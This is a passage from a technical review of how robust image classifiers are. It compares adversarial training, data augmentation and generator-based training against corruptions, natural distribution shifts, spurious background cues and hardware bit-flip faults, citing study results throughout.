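Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and 23 on glass blur, but lowered it by 17 on fog. The adversarially trained network was also 9 points less accurate on clean images, which accounts for much of the apparent harm elsewhere. Relative to each network's own clean accuracy, contrast changes lowered accuracy by 10 points for the adversarially trained network and 14 for the ordinary one, and snow lowered it by 5 and 11. Measured this way, fog was the only one of the 15 corruptions that hurt the adversarially trained network more than the ordinary one. Brightening lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by just 0.2 points, so a change outside the guarantee can still be harmless.

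Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. The adversarially trained network's mean accuracy under corruption is nearly 4 points higher than the ordinary network's, but its mean corruption error, another standard measure, is 8% worse. That measure divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's before averaging, so a rise from 10% to 27% in fog counts as a 2.7-fold increase and outweighs a large gain on glass blur.

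The frequency account predicts less well for low frequencies than for high ones. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency. This training lowered accuracy on the benchmark's heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, although it made the network steadier against low-frequency waves. Their explanation is that natural images hold most of their content in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad shading. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequency profile of ordinary networks also varies with the dataset, training method and architecture.

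In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how fine detail affects the classification of clean photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The version trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 was right and the ordinary network wrong on 4.3% of the images, which they call jammed. The reverse happened on 10.0%. Blurring away the fine detail gave the ordinary network the right answer on 31.8% of the jammed images, which suggests that the detail had misled it. However, almost any change would produce some recovery, because the ordinary network got every jammed image wrong to begin with. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some images.

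The fine detail does not mislead the network by itself, since the wrong label transferred in only 0.17% of cases when Zhang and colleagues transplanted the detail from a jammed image into another image. Cropping 2% off the edges freed about a third of the jammed images, but nearly as many others became jammed. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.5 to 3 didn't correct more misclassified images either. The jammed share fell from 4.6% to 3.6%, while the share that only the ordinary network got right rose from 7.6% to 16.9%.

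### A smaller budget

Studies disagreed for some time about whether adversarial training helps networks classify corrupted images. Yin and colleagues saw a gain in average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on the corrupted version of ImageNet, especially in fog and at low contrast. Part of the disagreement came from the perturbation budget used in training. According to Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, earlier studies had used published networks without adjusting the budget, which had been chosen for resisting attacks.

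Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. The 1/255 budget lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images from 16.6 to 10.8 points. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 gave slightly higher accuracy, 83.4%, even though the corruptions typically have an ℓ2 norm about ten times as large. Adversarial training therefore helped with changes much larger than its budget, but results on fog and contrast still got worse.

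Training on tiny worst-case changes prepares a network for large random ones better than training only on noisy images does. This is because a network trained only on noisy images becomes tuned to noise of one strength, as Kireev and colleagues found. In thousands of dimensions, random noise almost always has nearly the same length, so training leaves out weaker changes. Adversarial training can include them, because an attack can produce a change of any size up to its size limit. Leaving half of each training batch clean mostly fixes the problem and raises the noise-trained network's accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, above that of adversarial training. However, this comparison favors the noise-trained network, because the test includes the same kind of noise.

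The gain was much smaller on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes. There the best ℓ2 budget raised accuracy under corruption from 47.5% to 48.4%. ℓ∞ training raised it by 0.2 points and made calibration worse. A small budget is the better choice when robustness to weather is the main goal, but a network trained at 1/255 resists attacks of 8/255 poorly.

### The trade-off within one architecture

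Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models. They adversarially trained several architectures themselves with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which is half the usual CIFAR-10 value but four times the budget that worked best for Kireev and colleagues. The table shows how accuracy changed when adversarial training replaced ordinary training. The corruption score is 100 minus the mean corruption error relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012, so AlexNet would score 0. The last column averages results on ten datasets, three that resemble the training data and seven that differ from it.

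| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Corruption score | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 23.3 → 15.3 | 34.1 → 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 → 77.1 | 53.2 → 38.8 | 49.3 → 42.9 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 46.7 → 42.0 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 → 70.2 | 32.0 → 27.8 | 34.0 → 35.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 34.3 → 36.6 | 35.8 → 39.1 |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The other three are transformers, which compare patches from across the image. Within one architecture, adversarial training usually increased resistance to attacks but reduced resistance to corruption. However, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B withstands both better than an ordinary ResNet-50. A comparison that changes both the architecture and the training can therefore make adversarial training seem to improve resistance to corruption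 when it doesn't.

ViT, the original vision transformer, is the exception, at least on the ten-dataset average. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as extra training data for a design with few built-in assumptions about images. The ordinary ViT-B is also a weak starting point. Pretraining it to fill in hidden parts of images, a method called MAE, gave it a corruption score of 49.4, well above the 36.6 it reached with adversarial training.

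The hardened networks also needed less fine detail, as Yin and colleagues had described. Liu and colleagues measured how much detail they could filter out before a network lost its correct answer, and all 14 hardened models in that test tolerated more filtering than their ordinary counterparts. Hardened networks were often better on cartoons, paintings and images with altered textures, where shape is the main surviving cue. On the texture test, hardening raised ResNet-50's score from 7.4% to 13.2%. But relying on shape was evidently not enough to withstand noise, blur and weather at this budget.

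### Varied images and imitation weather

A more direct approach, called data augmentation, is to train the network on many kinds of altered images. AugMix, a widely used version, blends several transformed copies of an image. Its full form adds a loss term that encourages similar outputs for different blends of the same image.

In tests by Kireev and colleagues, the full form of AugMix reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for the best plain adversarial training. The gap was wider on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, at 59.3% against 48.4%. AugMix also left clean accuracy almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and raised it on ImageNet-100, so it is the better choice for common corruptions alone.

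The two methods also work together. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal signals as well as the pixels, so that the changes better match differences people notice. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy under corruption to 89.6% and 61.1%, but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 1.3 points.

Augmentation has to be varied to work this well. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes transformers fine-tuned on blurred or noisy photographs. Despite the title, these were ordinary corruptions, not attacks. Training on blur made almost no difference to accuracy on noise, and vice versa. Yin and colleagues had earlier trained networks on every available corruption except the one being tested. Accuracy on glass blur, which resembles several of the other corruptions, rose from 56.8%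 to 85.0%. Accuracy in fog rose by less than a point. AutoAugment, which used none of the benchmark's corruptions in training, did better in fog and improved on ordinary training for 14 of the 15 corruptions.

Handmade transformations may still look little like real snow. The alternative is to learn the change from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains classifiers with a model of natural variation, a network G(x, z) that redraws an image x under different conditions, with z controlling the details. The objective has the same form as before:

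min over θ of E [ max over z in Z of L(θ, G(x, z), y) ]

The worst case is now the worst choice of generator settings, so a pixel can change by far more than 8 levels as long as the result looks like, say, a snowy sign. Any guarantee covers only the snow the generator can produce.

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on small pictures of traffic signs in 14 classes. They chose z in three ways: one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, and a ten-step gradient search like PGD. The table shows accuracy at the heaviest of five severities, averaged over five training runs, with the generator also set to that severity.

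| Training | Heavy snow | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Generator, one random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Generator, worst of ten draws | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Generator, gradient search | 75.8% | 62.8% |

The generator clearly helped in snow, but the choice of training made little difference when the snow was lighter. At the second severity level, adversarial training reached 96.6% accuracy and the best combination of generator methods reached 97.2%. In rain, the generator improved calibration more than accuracy. Confidence and accuracy differed by 20 to 22 points in heavy rain with a generator, and by more than 30 without one.

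The comparison is not quite fair to the older methods. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency term, which had added 7 points on ImageNet-100, and gave adversarial training the large budget that Kireev and colleagues had found unhelpful for corruptions. The generator, by contrast, had learned the type of weather that appeared in the test, so these results provide little evidence about weather that nobody has photographed in advance. The classifier had only two convolutional layers, so larger networks may respond differently.

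Searching for the worst weather takes about ten times as much computation per batch as drawing it at random, and it rarely made a clear difference. In snow, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in both accuracy and calibration. The search did help in rain when the generator was set to a milder severity, raising accuracy in the heaviest rain from 66.1% with random draws to 70.2%. Both figures are higher than any achieved by training on the heaviest rain, so it is not always best to match the training severity to the worst expected weather.

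## New settings and misleading cues in real data

Software can add fog or noise to any photograph, so researchers can easily test for their effects. A new town is harder to simulate because its streets differ in lighting, camera angle, building style and many other ways that nobody has listed. Researchers call such changes natural distribution shift and measure their effects with newly collected photographs instead of altered ones.

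Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural. Methods that protected models against artificial changes mostly did little against natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

### Robustness beyond accuracy

The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, a repeat of the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in people's homes from unusual angles. A more accurate model usually does better on all of them, so a gain on new photographs may just reflect higher accuracy in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fitted a trend line through 78 ordinary models. The line gives the accuracy β that one would expect on the new photographs from a model's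 accuracy on the standard test. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on standard test)

Suppose that ordinary models with 72% standard accuracy typically score 60% on the new photographs. A hardened model with the same standard accuracy that scores 63% on them has an effective robustness of 3 points. But if that model had 76% standard accuracy and scored 65% on the new photographs before hardening, hardening lowered its score on them by 2 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and a useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

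Adversarial training often improved effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict, without improving accuracy under the shift itself. One test scored models on their worst prediction among neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. Yet among ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy between ordinary and worst frames, but they were less accurate on ordinary frames to begin with.

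Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One model trained against PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and beat its ordinarily trained counterpart by 5.7 points. Liu and colleagues later found gains on cartoons and paintings too. On ImageNetV2, a model's resistance to PGD was practically unrelated to its effective robustness, with a correlation of −0.05.

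Even the benefit of extra data was small and uneven. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model trained on 300 million additional images reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

### Hardened versions of CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The model turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, with an image's embedding close to those of texts that describe it. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Developers can therefore add new classes without retraining the model, a method called zero-shot classification. CLIP handles many natural shifts well but has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks, so researchers have tried to add it by fine-tuning the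 model on attacked images.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including six adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. The fine-tuned versions scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and 31.6% on RTA-100, which shows real objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat with a label reading "dog". Ordinary CLIP did better on both. A written label, like the stickers on the stop sign, changes the image more than any small pixel budget allows.

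Differences in model size could explain part of the gap. The audit compares the six robust models with three ordinary ones from OpenAI, but Jia and colleagues do not report the sizes of the image encoders or any attempt to match them. ImageNet-A can also magnify small differences in accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that, among ImageNet models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. If CLIP behaves similarly, fine-tuning that slightly reduces its accuracy on ordinary photographs could greatly reduce its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

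Comparisons at a fixed model size also show a loss. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) put different versions of the same image encoder, ViT-L/14, into LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures. Their method produced four of the six robust models in the audit. The table gives LLaVA's average score with each version on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The first column gives the budget used in fine-tuning.

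| Image encoder | No attack | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

TeCoA is adversarial training with the ImageNet class names as the possible answers. It protects the distances between images and those particular names, and can distort everything else that CLIP learned. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels. It makes the embedding of an attacked image stay close to the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image:

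max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder under training, x is the clean image and z is the attacked one. At a budget of 2/255, FARE lost about 5 points on clean images, while TeCoA lost nearly 15. FARE was also slightly more robust. Much of the loss on clean images therefore depends on how developers harden the model.

Some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuned a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with several methods and measured how far the weights moved. TeCoA moved them by 47% of their original overall length, ordinary fine-tuning by 38%, and WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, by 8%. Methods that moved the weights further generally lost more zero-shot accuracy. TeCoA ended at 38.75% and WiSE-FT at 60.40%, but WiSE-FT had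 no resistance to attack.

Chopra and colleagues then trained only small add-on matrices, with extra terms in the loss to keep the embeddings stable. This added some resistance to attack and kept average accuracy under natural shift at 57.0%, compared with 57.4% for the original CLIP. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also reports better results across domains when adversarial fine-tuning keeps the image-and-caption objective of CLIP's original training. Both results suggest a hardened model does best in new settings when it keeps most of what it learned from varied data.

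The quality of that data matters as well as the amount. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares ViT-L/14 CLIP models trained on different datasets. On moderately corrupted photographs, a model trained on 400 million examples failed 25.8% of the time. One trained on a much larger dataset with less quality control failed 22.0% of the time, and one trained on carefully filtered data failed 19.3% of the time. On paintings and other renditions, the choice of dataset made little difference.

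### Why hardening can favour the background

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on weak cues, but it can make the model rely more on misleading ones, such as the hedge behind a stop sign. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how this happens.

They analysed a linear model that predicts a number from spurious features and core features, which determine the answer. For normally distributed data, the average squared error under the worst attack is, with rounded constants,

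0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, ε the attacker's budget and ‖θ‖ the size of the model's weights. With no attack, the expression reduces to σ². As ε grows, large weights become more expensive, and the attacker's norm decides how to measure their size.

Suppose the sign's shape and the presence of a hedge are so closely correlated that a model could use either. The model could put a weight of 1 on the shape or split the weight equally between the two.

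| Attacker's norm | Measure of the weights | Shape only | Half shape, half hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, using a second cue makes the model harder to fool because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the two cues. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so adding a second cue does not help.

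That changes if the hedge is a larger signal than the shape. If its feature takes values three times as large, the model needs a weight of only 0.17 to get the same contribution from it, and the sum of the weights falls from 1 to 0.67. ℓ∞ training therefore also favours a spurious cue that is large enough.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. One experiment used ImageNet-9, in which objects are pasted onto new backgrounds, to compare accuracy when the background came from another image of the same class with accuracy when it came from a random class. Nine of the ℓ2 models lost more accuracy with random-class backgrounds than ordinary networks did, but only five of the ℓ∞ models did. For a ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7%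 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Tests on the Waterbirds dataset gave a similar result. In 95% of its training images, water birds appear over water or land birds over land, and the rest show the reverse. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on these images. The accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds was wider than the ordinary network's in all ten ℓ2 models and in six of the ten ℓ∞ models. This is strong evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds in these networks, but the ℓ∞ results are close to an even split.

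Their ObjectNet result is harder to interpret. Hardened networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, but ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as the background. Less accurate ordinary networks may also keep a smaller share, so a comparison with a trend line like the one Taori and colleagues used would have been stricter.

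A misleading cue can even raise a model's robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures in five classes were slightly red and most in the other five slightly green. The more reliable the tint, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A high score on familiar data can therefore depend on a cue that will fail elsewhere.

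### Majority and minority groups

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, asked when ℓ∞ perturbations make a model rely less on a spurious cue. They start from a formula for a linear classifier's accuracy on two groups of images. In the majority group the spurious cue agrees with the label, and in the minority group it points to the wrong one. The formula is equivalent to

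accuracy = Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

with a plus sign for the majority and a minus sign for the minority. Φ is the cumulative function of the normal distribution. The separabilities m₁ and m₂ measure how easy the core and spurious cues are to read, and τ is the weight on the spurious cue relative to the core cue.

Suppose the core cue, the sign, has a separability of 1 and the spurious cue, the hedge, has a separability of 4, so the hedge is easier to detect. With τ = 0.5, accuracy is Φ(3/√2), or 98.3%, on the majority group and Φ(−1/√2), or 24.0%, on the minority group. The table also covers two smaller values of τ and shows accuracy on two mixtures of the groups.

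| τ | Majority | Minority | 95% majority, 5% minority | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 24.0% | 94.6% | 61.1% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 50.0% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Halving the weight on the hedge more than doubles accuracy on signs without a hedge and lowers accuracy on signs with one by only 2 points. But if 95% of the training signs have hedges, overall accuracy falls from 94.6% to 94.0%. Ordinary training therefore does not favor the change, and a developer who looks only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

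Wang, Pan and Wang next worked out how τ changes when the training images contain small adversarial perturbations. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. ℓ∞ perturbations could improve accuracy on an equal mixture of the groups if the spurious correlation was moderate, or if it was strong but the core cue was easier to read than the spurious one. This is probably because shifting both cues by the same amount removes a larger share of the weaker cue.

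Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can make the problem worse when the correlation is strong and the spurious cue is the easier one. The hedge example meets both conditions, with separabilities of 1 and 4 and a 95% majority, so adversarial training would be a poor way to lower τ from 0.5 to 0.25.

Standard adversarial training gave results that matched the theory, but all the experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features. Nobody has a good way to measure how separable a hedge and a stop sign are in real photographs. The theory explains why ℓ∞ networks gave mixed results in the background tests, but developers cannot yet use it to predict the result for a particular network.

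### Bird recordings and new tasks

The clearest benefit of adversarial training under natural distribution shift is in sound classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, which pick up wind, background noise and several birds at once. The networks' inputs were spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

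The main measure was mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every species, a network ranks all recordings of that species above all the others. Adversarial training raised the average over seven test locations from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was at a noisy site with many overlapping calls. Some sites showed no gain, and one network got slightly worse at one of them. None of these recordings contained an attack, so adversarial training improved ordinary performance in a new setting.

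The input attacks may not account for all of the improvement. The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, which is known to help networks generalise, and Heinrich and colleagues compared it with training that had neither kind of perturbation. Sites that differed more from the training recordings tended to benefit more, but seven sites are too few to establish a pattern. Background noise and different microphones change a recording in ways that resemble corruption more than a misleading cue such as a hedge, which may be why the result was so favourable.

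Hardened networks can also be a better starting point for learning a new task. Moayeri and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which found that features from robust ImageNet models gave higher accuracy on new tasks than features from ordinary ones. This happened even though the robust models were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Transfer learning requires labelled examples of the new task, so this advantage could help a developer who can collect and label signs from the new country, but not a car that crosses the border without retraining.

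### Do robust models categorise as people do?

People recognise a stop sign whether or not there is a hedge nearby. If adversarial training taught networks to use the same cues as people, it should help in settings nobody anticipated. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images designed to make robust classifiers disagree.

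One study used four strong ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, such as "lion" and "garbage truck", the researchers searched an image generator's output for pictures that one classifier confidently put in the first class and the other in the second. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 images, with ten people judging each one.

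Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with a rival. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average agreement had to be 50%, because anyone who picks one of two labels agrees with one classifier and disagrees with the other. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than its rivals. In a simulation where people judged images as one of the classifiers did, that classifier agreed with them at least 85.5% of the time.

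Images not aimed at a particular classifier are a fairer test of its everyday behaviour. Reznik and colleagues showed all the images to 17 other robust models, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More attack-resistant models did not agree with people noticeably more often.

All 21 classifiers were robust, so these results do not show whether adversarial training moved them closer to human judgement or further from it. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work with small images in which people tended to agree with a robust model rather than an ordinary one. Adversarial training may well bring networks closer to human judgement and still leave a wide gap. Most photographs from a new town lie far outside the range of changes that this training covers.

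### Resistance to attack in a new setting

Models may also be attacked in new settings, so it matters whether their resistance to attack holds up there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 models on images from 23 kinds of shift, both natural and artificial. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points under these shifts. For ImageNet models, it fell by 27 points.

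On CIFAR-10, the robustness of the strongest model in the comparison fell from 70.8% on the standard test images to 44.5% on shifted ones. A much weaker model fell from 43.3% to 25.4%. The stronger model lost more points but kept a slightly larger share of its robustness, 63% against 59%, and remained well ahead.

Robust accuracy on familiar images was a good predictor of robust accuracy on new ones. For four natural variants of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that the average closely followed a straight line:

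robust accuracy after the shift = 0.64 × robust accuracy before − 6.3

The line predicts 25.7% for a model with 50% robust accuracy and 38.5% for one with 70%. Even a model that resisted every attack on the standard images would reach only about 58%, if the line held that far. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues predict that current methods could reach at most 43% under the shifts they tested. The published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), concludes that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift.

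The line is less reliable for some kinds of change, including ImageNet-A, noise, fog and low contrast, and for some of the best models. Gaussian noise lowered one model's robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average drop of 9. A developer who expects such conditions would need to attack the model under them, because its score on standard images could be badly misleading.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found another exception to the general ordering. They adversarially fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The first updated every weight. The second, LoRA, froze the original weights and trained small added matrices. The third, their own method, briefly ran adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then updated only the top 5% of the weights in the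 network's main layers. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Test images | All weights | LoRA | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% / 43.6% | 79.5% / 41.6% | 82.6% / 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 72.8% / 25.1% | 66.5% / 27.1% | 70.0% / 28.2% |
| CINIC-10 (shrunken ImageNet photographs) | 60.6% / 22.5% | 56.8% / 23.3% | 59.1% / 24.3% |

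Full training, which updates every weight, gave better robust accuracy than LoRA on the standard images but worse on both sets of new images. Updating only the selected weights gave the best robust accuracy throughout, and its lead over full training grew from less than 1 point on CIFAR-10 to about 3 on CIFAR-10.1. Full training still had the highest clean accuracy in every row, so the better choice depends on how likely an attack is.

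As with CLIP, keeping most of the pretrained weights seems to help in new settings. The CINIC-10 result is weaker evidence for this, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. All the robust accuracy figures come from PGD, so AutoAttack would probably lower them. Even under PGD, none of the three networks classified more than 29% of the attacked new images correctly.

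## Flipped bits and failed memory

A hardware fault damages the classifier itself, whereas fog, an unfamiliar town or an attacker's stickers change the image it receives. Adversarial training doesn't prepare a network for such damage, and in two experiments it made small networks more sensitive to it. Developers get better protection by training with faults, capping the values that one layer can pass to the next, and checking memory and arithmetic for errors.

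### How faults arise

A transient fault, or soft error, corrupts a value without damaging the chip, so the same calculation usually comes out right the next time. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell that always reads as zero, stays in the hardware. Some defective chips fall between the two and give wrong results only for certain inputs.

Radiation is a common cause of transient faults. A neutron that strikes a chip can flip a bit in memory or disturb a calculation. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts the natural rate for a modern GPU, the type of chip that runs most large networks, at about one error every three to four years. At that rate, ten million cars with one GPU each would have roughly 8,000 errors a day.

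Bits also flip more often when a memory chip runs at a lower supply voltage, which saves energy but narrows the margin between a stored 0 and a stored 1. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects typical bit error rates, the share of bits that are wrong. The last two columns of the table multiply these rates by the number of bits in ResNet-50 at 32-bit precision and in a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

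| Memory | Bit error rate | Wrong bits in ResNet-50 | Wrong bits in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0008 to 0.008 | 0.1 to 1 |
| On-chip memory, normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.08 to 8 | 11 to 1,100 |
| On-chip memory, reduced voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 8 to 80 | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 800 to 8,000 | 110,000 to 1.1 million |

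These counts assume that the rate applies to every weight at once. On-chip memory holds only part of a large model at a time, so the real counts there would be lower.

Manufacturing defects and wear cause recurring faults. When a chip computes a wrong result without signalling an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices in its data centres, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. It attributes the increase to the denser circuits of AI chips.

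Testing chips before use catches only some of these defects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips entered service, another quarter within the first two months, a further 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until the arithmetic goes wrong.

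Attackers can also flip bits deliberately by physically disturbing the memory, choosing the bits that do the most harm. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on a ResNet-18 in which 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Memory running at reduced voltage could flip about as many bits by chance, but most would do much less harm.

### What one bit can do

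The damage from a flipped bit depends on the number format. Suppose a network stores each weight as an 8-bit integer. The eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 3 is 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit gives 2. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125. The network multiplies this integer by a fixed scale to get the actual weight. With a scale of 0.01, the weight jumps from 0.03 to −1.25. This is a serious error, but no single flip can cause a larger one, because none can move the integer by more than 128 steps.

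A 32-bit floating-point number has no such limit, which is how a single flip could turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in the earlier example. The format represents a value as

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

Since 0.5 is 2⁻¹, its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. The same flip in a weight of 1.5 produces a reserved code that means "not a number", or NaN, and almost any calculation that uses a NaN gives another NaN. In a weight of 3 the top exponent bit is already 1, so the flip shrinks the weight to almost zero. Most trained weights are well below 2 in size, so this flip usually makes them enormous.

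Large models mostly use 16-bit formats. In float16, which has five exponent bits, flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768. The bfloat16 format keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. A random flip is also twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in bfloat16 as in the 32-bit format, because bfloat16 has half as many bits. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) ranked formats by how well language models recovered from a flip. Integers ranked best, followed by float16, 32-bit numbers and bfloat16.

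### From a wrong weight to a wrong answer

Many faults have no effect on the answer. The network may multiply the wrong value by zero, or the correct label's score may be far enough ahead of the others that the error doesn't change the result. Other faults crash the program, which at least makes the failure obvious, but the dangerous ones change the answer without any warning.

An error can also spread through the network. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so one wrong weight affects a whole layer of output. Even a brief fault in the arithmetic can corrupt several neighbouring values, according to Cavagnero and colleagues.

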